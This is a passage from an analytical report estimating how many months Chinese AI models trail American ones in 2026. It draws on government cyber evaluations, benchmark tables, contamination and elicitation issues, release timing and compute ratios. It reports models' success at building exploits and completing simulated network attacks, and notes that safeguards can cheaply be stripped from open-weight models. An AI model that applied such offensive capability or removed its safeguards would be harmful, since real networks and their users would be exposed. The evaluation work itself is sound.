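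The other tests take place on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the cyber frontier even when new.

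UK AISI concluded from these results that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber. V4 Pro's result on the cyber range falls outside that estimate, since a model that does worse than a seven-month-old one is more than seven months behind. UK AISI treats cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The estimate may overstate the gap, because UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the Chinese models, and their true ability is probably a little higher.

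UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights. On ExploitBench, where models try to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. K3 did not achieve the worst outcome for a victim, which is letting the attacker run any code on the machine, on any of the 41 tasks. The most cyber-capable models achieved it on 20 on average. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, but this success applies only to small, weakly protected networks because the range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

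The joint assessment does not give the lag in months. The six-month figure often cited with it comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Froman (2026) interviewed in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. McGuire also said China was six to eight months behind overall.

Six months may be slightly too long an estimate of K3's lag in cyber. K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, and CAISI had matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability with that of Opus 4.6, which came out 5.3 months before K3. But K3 scored far below the 57 per cent that CAISI had recorded on ExploitBench for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched 3.3 months before K3. A lag of between 3.3 and 5.3 months would fit the published scores, though this is a rough estimate because K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone.

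### GLM-5.3 and the Mythos comparison

UK AISI warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close to doing so. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

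Z.ai's own results show that its GLM-5.3 model finds vulnerabilities as well as American frontier models do but is worse at exploiting them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent. In a six-hour test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

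GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score is more than double that of GLM-5.2, which was announced two months earlier. It is close to Mythos Preview's 57 per cent, though Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently. Mythos Preview was just over four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the CCP published a joint report on Chinese models. They wrote that nobody could still assume China was "safely six months behind" in critical areas of national security, particularly cyber. Their main example comes from an American frontier developer they do not name, which reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model, presumably GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The committees count five months between the two models.

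Five months is only slightly less than six and well within the range UK AISI had already published. The committees' stronger argument is about who can get the capability. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, but anyone can download Z.ai's model. The committees estimate that removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing power.

### The estimates side by side

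The table lists the main estimates in months, roughly in order of the period they cover. It includes two estimates of K3's lag on the ECI, one calculated from scaling01's preliminary scores and a later one from Epoch's September data.

| Source | Chinese-developed models | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best model on each day | ECI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
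| UK AISI, January to September 2025 | Open-weight models | Internal cyber tests | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight models, mostly Chinese | ECI | 4, or 6 by the stricter definition |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber ranges | More than 7 |
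| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four fields | About 6, from release dates |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | About 4, from release dates |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| McGuire, in Froman, summer 2026 | Kimi K3 | Reading of the joint cyber tests | About 6 |
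| McGuire, in Froman, summer 2026 | Chinese models overall | Expert judgment | 6 to 8 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Not stated | 3 to 6 |
| House Homeland Security Committee, November 2026 | Z.ai's newest model | A developer's test of building attacks | About 5 |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware, late 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |

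These rows are not independent, and they don't all measure the same quantity. Several describe the same model, and two of the three Epoch rows use the same index. The open-weight rows also leave out Chinese models that companies offer only through an API, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which was the best Chinese model on the ECI for part of 2026. Still, the estimates vary less than the claims made in public debate. None of the 2026 estimates supports a lag of only a few weeks or of more than about eight months.

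### Coding, cyber and mathematics

The lag varies a good deal by field. CAISI's July assessment gives percentage scores for both Chinese models and for two American models from April 2026.

| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | ExploitBench | not tested | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
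| Software | PortBench | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 73.5 | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

CAISI's mathematics benchmarks are too easy to separate Chinese models from American ones. All three use problems at the level of high-school competitions, and all four models in the table scored at least 95 per cent on each. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 a special prompt from Z.ai, without which its mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. On FrontierMath, which is much harder, Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old American model.

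The gap in coding depends heavily on the kind of work. In July, Arena voters preferred K3's web pages to those of every American model. GLM-5.2 was about six points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI has never published. The best Chinese models were about as good on PortBench as GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller and cheaper models, which scored 41 per cent in CAISI's May evaluation. The lag might be zero for building a website, but it was probably longer than average for moving a large program to a new language.

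In cyber, the gap is larger when the model must carry out more of an attack alone. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on UK AISI's short tasks and by nearly seven on its long ones. According to Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at turning them into attacks. Chinese models seem to catch up sooner on short tasks with a clear answer than on long tasks where one mistake ruins the rest. Results on The Last Ones and PortBench also fit this pattern. Still, two test suites and a handful of models are weak evidence for a general rule.

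The variation between fields also explains how Moonshot could present K3 as nearly equal to the best American models. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

### Is the lag growing?

CAISI's May evaluation of V4 Pro charted the best American and Chinese models over time, and the trend lines for the two groups move apart. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared this chart with the Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap had stayed roughly constant.

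The two conflict less than they appear to. The vertical distance between CAISI's lines is a gap in scores, which can widen while the lag in months stays the same if the leader speeds up. According to Epoch AI, the American frontier rose almost twice as fast on the ECI over the last two years as over the two years before. A seven-month lag now equals about 8 ECI points, but at half the present pace it would equal only about 4. CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, which describes a steady lag. If the chart's two straight lines continued, the lag in months would grow too, but CAISI did not forecast that.

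The chart also came after a poor half-year for Chinese developers. In Epoch AI's spring 2026 scores, the best Chinese model of late July 2025 had 145.8 points and the best one in December had 146.5. Over the same months, the American frontier rose from 147.4 to 154.2. The gap grew from less than two points to nearly eight. It was still nearly eight in late April 2026 but had fallen to about five by the day K3 launched.

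The lag rose and fell several times during 2026. The table shows the lag since the first American model that was better than the best Chinese one. The first three rows use Epoch's spring scores and the rest use its September scores.

| Date in 2026 | Best Chinese-developed model | First better American model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| 30 March | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 | 7.7 |
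| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |
| 15 July | Qwen3.7-Max | GPT-5.2 Pro | 7.1 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |
| 1 September | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.9 |

On the days when Moonshot released a new model, the lag was 5.7, then 5.0, then 4.4 months. This could be a slow narrowing, but each drop is only about three weeks, and the error in K3's score alone could shift the lag by about two months in either direction. The apparent trend also depends on the dates compared, since the lag shrank from March to July and grew from July to September. Over the whole of 2026 to that point, a stable lag of around six months fits the data at least as well as a trend in either direction.

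The evidence that the gap is narrowing is strongest in cyber. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for the two it tested in mid-2026. GLM-5.3's results, if they hold up, put it near the short end of the later range. These results matter more than K3's because the American frontier had just made one of its largest jumps in cyber, and a Chinese developer seems to have matched it within about five months.

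Some observers are surprised that the gap has stayed stable. American companies have far more money and computing power, yet they "can't seem to pull away in capabilities", according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. McGuire told Froman in the summer that China was not falling further behind, but predicted that the American advantage would grow over the following year.

### The standings at the end of 2026

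By late November the gap appeared larger on the most-watched ranking, the Artificial Analysis index. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were tied at 60 points, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 and Claude Opus 5 at 63. By 27 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was at 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, so the gap had grown from three points to 18. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models between those two, according to Tom's Hardware.

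Artificial Analysis changed the index between August and November, so scores from the two months are not directly comparable. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the successor to K3, and Moonshot is very unlikely to have made its model 13 points worse. One of the added tests measures how often a model makes up facts, and Chinese models do relatively badly on it. The rest of the change presumably reflects the new American models. Without scores for the August models on the November version, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

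On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. The contrast with November's figures shows how quickly the standings can shift when both the tests and the leading models change.

In November, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but Chinese developers no longer had a clear lead among small models that people can run on their own computers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini, a new model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, both scored 20 points on the index.

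Tom's Hardware suggested that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightened access to advanced chips and American developers defended their models against distillation. It cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had already delayed its releases because it had fewer chips. The projected nine months is longer than any lag listed above in months for models released in 2026. ChinaTalk's figure in December was still six to seven months.

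## What can benchmarks and release dates get wrong?

Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones, yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed". In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in Arena's voting. In October Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, put the gap at 3 per cent on LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks. It had been 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. Four days after Lea, China Daily reported a record low of 3 per cent, which seems to be the same figure.

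### How a 3 per cent gap can be a six-month lag

Neither percentage measures time. On Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 per cent of 1,464, but the zero point on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the gap would be about 8 per cent, even though voters' preferences would be the same. On the usual Elo scale, a 39-point lead means that voters pick the higher-rated model about 56 times in 100.

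Older ratings can be used to convert those 39 points into months. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI's best model had 1,322 points in early 2023, so the top American rating rose by only 181 points, or 14 per cent, in about three years. At that pace, a 39-point gain takes seven to eight months. The pace has been faster since February 2025, when the best American model had 1,405 points, and the same gain takes about five months. A gap of 2.7 per cent on Arena therefore fits a lag of five to eight months.

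Unlike Arena, LiveBench has a maximum score of 100. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The table compares their errors instead, assuming each score is the percentage of questions the model got right. The last row also assumes that 10% of the questions are faulty and have no right answer. LiveBench may have fewer, but a review cited by Stanford HAI found invalid questions in all nine of the widely used benchmarks it covered.

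| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Anthropic's best model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 81.1 | 83.4 | Anthropic's is 3% higher |
| Errors per 100 questions | 18.9 | 16.6 | DeepSeek makes 14% more |
| Errors if 10 questions are faulty | 8.9 | 6.6 | DeepSeek makes 35% more |

Near the top of a benchmark's range, a model can be many months behind another and still score almost as high. Six months of progress is about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On a test where scores rise as steeply with ECI as they do on ARC-AGI, two models seven ECI points apart might score 68 and 32 per cent in the middle of the range, but 99 and 96 per cent near the top.

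But the ceiling doesn't fully explain the LiveBench result. On a test that steep, a model six months behind Anthropic's model, which scored 83.4, would score about 54. With WeirdML's gentler slope, it would score about 74. V4.1 Flash scored 81, so it is probably less than six months behind on LiveBench's kind of question, though this is only one model on one test. It ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. On the Artificial Analysis index in late November, the best Chinese model was 28 per cent below the best American one.

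A test can also become too easy to show a gap. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to measure models of every period on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular era. When US and Chinese models both score close to 100, as they do on CAISI's three mathematics tests, their scores look nearly equal however large the lag is.

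### Who chooses the tests

Moonshot published Kimi K3's scores on 35 benchmarks. scaling01 counted 12 for vision, 12 for agentic work, eight for coding and three for reasoning and knowledge. Moonshot reported no results for cyber, biology, chemistry, very long documents or hard mathematics, and none of its tests measured how many tokens K3 needed to reach an answer. scaling01 rated some of the coding tests highly and accepted that K3 was comparable to American frontier models at coding. But vision and agentic work made up more than two-thirds of the list, so the number of tests K3 won is weak evidence of its general capability. Independent testers soon found K3 well behind in cyber and mathematics, two of the fields Moonshot had skipped.

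The lag tends to look shorter when developers choose the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro gives a rough idea of how much shorter. CAISI's own tests implied a lag of eight months, but it read DeepSeek's published scores as implying about two, a difference of about six months. *A week of new models*, from aicentral, reports that DeepSeek's technical report put the model three to six months behind the frontier, which is two to five months less than CAISI's tests implied.

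Item response theory only partly removes this error. It adjusts for the difficulty of each test, but it will still overestimate a model's capability if the developer reports scores only in the model's strongest fields.

Reporters can make a similar mistake by treating the gap in one field as the overall gap. Tom's Hardware described GLM-5.3 as six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 "in intelligence". Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months covers only cyber tasks, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3 could be closer in web development or further behind in mathematics.

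### Training towards the test

If a model has seen a test's questions during training, its score partly measures memory, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble a test without copying its questions. Interconnects calls this "benchmaxxing" when it goes so far that the model's scores no longer match its performance in real use, and describes a mild form as standard practice in the industry. Many companies buy training data specifically for the benchmarks where they are behind.

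If all developers optimized equally for public benchmarks, all scores would rise and the lag would hardly change. The lag looks too short only if Chinese developers do this more. According to Interconnects, Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because its scores affect its share price and help it raise money.

The usual remedy is a private test, whose questions the tester keeps secret. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that, before GLM-5.2 came out, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He suggested that Chinese developers were teaching to the test, perhaps without meaning to.

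CAISI's software tests show a similar difference. Claude Opus 4.6's odds of success were 1.3 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 1.9 times on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. But PortBench also differs in its tasks, which require a model to rewrite a whole program, and Chinese models may be weaker at such long tasks regardless of secrecy. To isolate the effect of secrecy, a tester would need to write two sets of questions of the same kind and publish only one.

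Interconnects defends GLM-5.3's benchmark scores as "the real deal" and attributes them to Z.ai's narrower focus. OpenAI and Anthropic have to serve a very wide range of uses, whereas Z.ai can concentrate on the most valuable ones, and its flagship models don't handle images. A narrower model can be close to the frontier on the tasks that popular benchmarks cover and further behind elsewhere. thezvi's *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* treats an open model's benchmark scores as a ceiling on its quality, since nearly everything except speed and price tends to be worse than the scores suggest. The two views are compatible, and both imply that popular tests understate the lag on work they don't cover.

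American developers have faced the same suspicions. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using specialised versions of its Llama 4 model to climb the rankings, and perhaps of training it on test questions, which Meta disputed. Stanford HAI also cites an analysis warning that developers may be able to privately test several versions of a model on Arena. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best will get a higher score partly through luck. If American developers do this, the rankings could overstate the American lead.

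### Prompts, tokens and safeguards

A score also depends on how much effort the tester puts into getting a model's best work. Researchers call this elicitation, and it covers the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use and the number of tokens it may spend. The prompt from Z.ai that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores in CAISI's tests only told the model how to format its answers. On one test, GLM-5.2 scored slightly above Claude Opus 4.8 with the prompt and would have scored near GPT-5.4 mini without it.

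Testers who know American models better may not get the best performance out of Chinese ones, which would make the lag look too long. UK AISI allowed for this, saying its cyber results probably understated the Chinese models' abilities a little. CAISI ran the Chinese models on their developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check its setup.

For agentic tests, CAISI fixed the number of tokens a model could spend, although token prices differ widely between models. In spring 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million output tokens from V4 Pro. OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5, according to aicentral, so a dollar bought more than eight times as many tokens from DeepSeek. With equal budgets in dollars, V4 Pro could have worked much longer on each problem, and the gap would probably have been smaller. A token cap also hurts models that reason less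 efficiently than their rivals, and scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than American models. The size of this effect in months is unknown.

The gap in cyber capability that CAISI measured is larger than the gap in what the models will do for an ordinary customer. CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off to reduce refusals. The public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 keep those safeguards on. In a separate test of ten exploit-building tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused.

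### Price and model size

The ECI and CAISI's scale don't measure price, which may matter more to a buyer than the last few points of capability. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored about 17 per cent higher than GLM-5.2 on an average of benchmark tasks and cost more than ten times as much, according to Hindustan Times. For routine work, many companies would reasonably choose GLM-5.2.

Some of the Chinese discount comes from comparing a weaker Chinese model with a stronger American one, and the price difference is smaller between models of equal ability. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model CAISI found that was about as capable as V4 Pro and not much more expensive. On the tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

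Size matters because larger models generally cost more to run. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 infers from a remark by the head of Cursor, a coding company, that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion. If Moonshot needed nearly twice as many parameters to match Opus 4.8, its methods are further behind than its scores suggest. But the figure for Opus is second-hand, and GLM-5.3 is a strong counterexample. Interconnects puts GLM-5.3 at about 750 billion parameters, roughly a quarter as many as K3, and reports that it beat K3 on many benchmarks.

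scaling01 also points out that capability scores leave out how many copies of a model a country can run, and how fast. By ChinaTalk's account, the leading American developers have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, so they could put far more copies to work. That would matter a great deal in a conflict between the two countries, but nobody can express it as a number of months on the ECI.

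### Release dates

A lag counted from public releases is wrong if one side waits longer than the other before releasing a finished model. The correction needs only the two holding times:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + American holding time − Chinese holding time

Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April. A Chinese developer finishes an equally good model in September and releases it in October. Measured by release dates, the American lead is six months, although the American developer finished its model eight months earlier.

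ChinaTalk argues that release dates understate the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The article adds two months to the lead to account for this, which would raise Epoch AI's average from seven months to nine. The two months are a personal estimate that can be checked only roughly against known cases.

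The American lab OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. Anthropic, also American, gave its staff Mythos Preview six weeks before launch, and the public got the comparable Fable 5 about two months after that launch. Interconnects estimates that the Chinese lab Z.ai usually waits days rather than months to release a model, though Z.ai planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks. These cases are consistent with a two-month difference in release delays between American and Chinese labs.

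But o3 and Mythos Preview are conspicuous examples, and the average wait before an American release may be shorter. According to Interconnects, SpaceXAI probably releases its models almost as quickly as Chinese developers do. scaling01 suggests that more thorough American safety testing could add about a month to the lead. The evidence better supports adding one to two months than a firm two.

The seven-month average may also already include some of the holding time. In Epoch AI's data from late 2025, o3 is the first American model that clearly beats an Alibaba model released on 25 July 2025. Alibaba was 3.3 months behind counting from o3's release, and 7.1 months behind counting from o3's announcement. Epoch reports a minimum gap of four months for the whole period, so it may have used the announcement date for o3. If it did, adding a full two months would count part of the holding time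 twice.

The holding time can also change. If American developers held their models for two more months before release, the public lag would shrink by two months even if Chinese developers worked no faster. According to Interconnects, the difference in waiting times is probably the main reason Chinese developers seem to stay so close to the frontier. While an American company tests a finished model, its Chinese competitors can keep improving theirs.

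The holding time belongs in an estimate of how far American developers have got, but not in an estimate of what a customer or a criminal can obtain.

### The objections to CAISI

CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro was eight months behind was among the longest of 2026, and part of it rests on tests that outsiders can't inspect, such as PortBench. CAISI also gave five fields equal weight, which is open to dispute. ARC-AGI-2 was the only benchmark for abstract reasoning, so it counted for a fifth of the result, and V4 Pro did badly on it. When CAISI left out abstract reasoning in July, its estimate fell to six months, though for a different model.

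CAISI can reply that a private test works because it is secret, and that it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, so it could not have picked the ones V4 Pro failed. It also ran the Chinese models on its own servers, which kept the questions from their developers. It used cloud services to reach the American models, so any leak would be more likely to help them.

The other objection is that CAISI belongs to the government of one of the two competitors. The Decoder wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". In 2025 CAISI announced its DeepSeek results under a headline about "shortcomings and risks" and warned of dangers to national security. Its findings also appear in policy advocacy. An article in Just Security cites CAISI's five reports on Chinese models and calls for Washington to take direct action to "degrade China's AI developers".

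Political pressure on CAISI became more visible in 2026. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that one head of CAISI had lost the job after four days and the next had resigned after three months. Khanna also cited reports that CAISI had been unable to publish some assessments and had stopped publishing findings on propaganda in Chinese models. If officials choose which assessments to publish, the published ones could mislead even when every score is accurate.

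It is hard to say whether such pressure would lengthen or shorten the reported lag. A long lead makes export controls look successful, while a short one helps officials who argue that the country can't risk regulation. CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese developers, including V4 Pro's lower costs and nearly equal performance in mathematics, and it gave GLM-5.2 the prompt that raised its scores.

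Other testers have reached similar results. Tveit Ihle's range of eight to ten months on private tests includes CAISI's estimate of eight. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cyber, the low end of UK AISI's range of four to seven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the two institutes also tested K3 together and found it far behind on cyber exploits. Britain and Norway are American allies, so these checks are not neutral. But UK AISI has no obvious wish to exaggerate the American lead, since its own figures show the lag in cyber shrinking. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* used those figures to argue that the gap is closing. CAISI's position is a good reason to compare its scores with those of other testers, but so far the comparison gives little sign that its position has skewed them.

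### Which errors a reader can correct

Percentage gaps are the easiest to correct. A reader can look up when the leading country first passed the follower's current score on the same test and count the months since then. If the test has few old scores or both sides are near its ceiling, another test is better.

The correction for public tests is rougher. If a lag is measured only with public benchmarks, Tveit Ihle's figures suggest adding about four months, though they predate GLM-5.2 and may not apply to newer models. CAISI's estimates already include private tests, so adding four months to them would correct for the same error twice. The correction also doesn't apply to a cyber lag that UK AISI measured with its internal tests.

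To estimate the lag between finished models, a reader can add one or two months to a lag counted from public releases. This raises Epoch's seven-month average to eight or nine months, probably nearer eight if Epoch already counted o3 from its announcement. Readers can't correct the other errors themselves. Finding out what a better prompt or a larger token budget would do requires rerunning the tests, and the leading American developers don't publish the size of their models or what they cost to run.

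## How much do Chinese developers gain by following American ones?

The most frequently cited estimate is that Chinese developers gain about half a year, a figure from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. According to ChinaTalk, IFP calculated that the American advantage in computing power alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens it by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months match the lag that Epoch AI and others have measured. Both of IFP's estimates rest on uncertain inputs, and the evidence would fit a distillation gain of anywhere from three to eight months.

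### The gap in computing power

Developers use computing power, or compute, to train models, run them for customers and test new methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that most of what AI companies spend on compute goes to experiments. A company with few chips therefore has fewer chances to find out which methods work.

Estimates of the American advantage in computing power range from about five times to 50 times, because they count different things. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, but Chinese companies also use many American chips. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China has 14 per cent, a ratio of just over five. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also uses a ratio of five. IFP's figure of 16 compares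 the leading developers on each side and includes the compute that Chinese developers rent abroad. Epoch AI found that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

IFP's comparison seems the most relevant, because the leading developers train the models that determine the size of the lead. AI Futures Project points out that national totals include chips that go to smaller companies and to uses other than AI.

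Part of the gap comes from spending. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on capital projects in 2025, far more than Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years. Most of the rest comes from export controls. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have stopped the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines, which no other company makes. Since December 2024, American rules have also banned sales to China of the special memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026.

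80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smugglers bring in others, but the largest source is renting time in foreign data centres. In January 2026 the American government approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but the Chinese government told companies to hold off buying it, to protect China's own chip industry. Enforcement can make a large difference. After Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips under American pressure, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

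### From a compute ratio to months

An analyst converting a compute ratio into a time lag has to account for better methods as well as more chips. Researchers do this with effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. If new methods let a developer reach the same capability with a third of the compute, its effective compute triples with the same chips.

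Suppose the leader has 16 times the follower's compute, and both use equally good methods. The follower will match the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown 16-fold. The time this takes depends on how fast effective compute grows:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A ratio of 16 gives a lag of 13 months if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, since ln(16) is 2.77, ln(13) is 2.56, and 2.77 ÷ 2.56 is 1.08 years. This growth rate is derived from IFP's two headline figures, so it can't confirm them, and IFP may have calculated its result another way. 80,000 Hours says that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as quadrupling their chips would. On this formula, a fourfold gain corresponds to 6.5 months, exactly half the figure for a 16-fold gain, so IFP's published figures are at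 least consistent with each other.

The answer changes a great deal with the inputs. The table gives the lag in months for several compute ratios and growth rates.

| Compute ratio | Effective compute grows 5-fold a year | 13-fold a year | 30-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.0 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 17.2 | 10.8 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 20.7 | 13.0 | 9.8 |

With a compute ratio of five and growth of 13-fold a year, compute alone would explain nearly all of the measured lag, leaving almost nothing to attribute to distillation. With a ratio of 16 and slower growth, Chinese developers would be gaining more than a year from sources other than compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* converts a tenfold advantage into a lead of one to two years, which implies growth of between three and ten times a year. At those rates, IFP's ratio of 16 would give a lead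 of 14 to 29 months.

Nobody has settled how fast effective compute grows, mainly because software progress is hard to measure. If efficiency triples every year, physical compute has to grow a little more than fourfold for effective compute to grow 13-fold. One participant in the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considered threefold too low. The participant found it plausible that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 16- to 26-fold a year, but thought this overestimated the underlying progress. If efficiency grew 16-fold a year and physical compute still grew a little more than fourfold, IFP's 13 months would shrink to about eight.

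Those faster estimates already include the benefit of following, so they don't show that distillation hardly matters. They measure how quickly the resources needed to match an old result fall, which happens partly because developers can train on the outputs of models that already achieved it.

The 13-month estimate also assumes that both sides use equally good methods. Chinese developers know many of the same methods because American researchers published them or because the methods spread informally. So the estimate is the lag Chinese developers would have without distillation but with everything else they learn from American work. If they had to discover every method alone, they would probably be further behind.

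The measured lag offers a rough check on the gain from distillation. Subtracting a lag of 6.5 months from IFP's 13 leaves 6.5 months for distillation. But American developers often hold finished models longer before release than Chinese developers do, and correcting for that would raise the lag to about eight months and leave only about five for distillation. This check is only as reliable as the compute ratio and growth rate used in it, so IFP also needed direct evidence of what distillation can do.

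### What DeepSeek's experiments show about distillation

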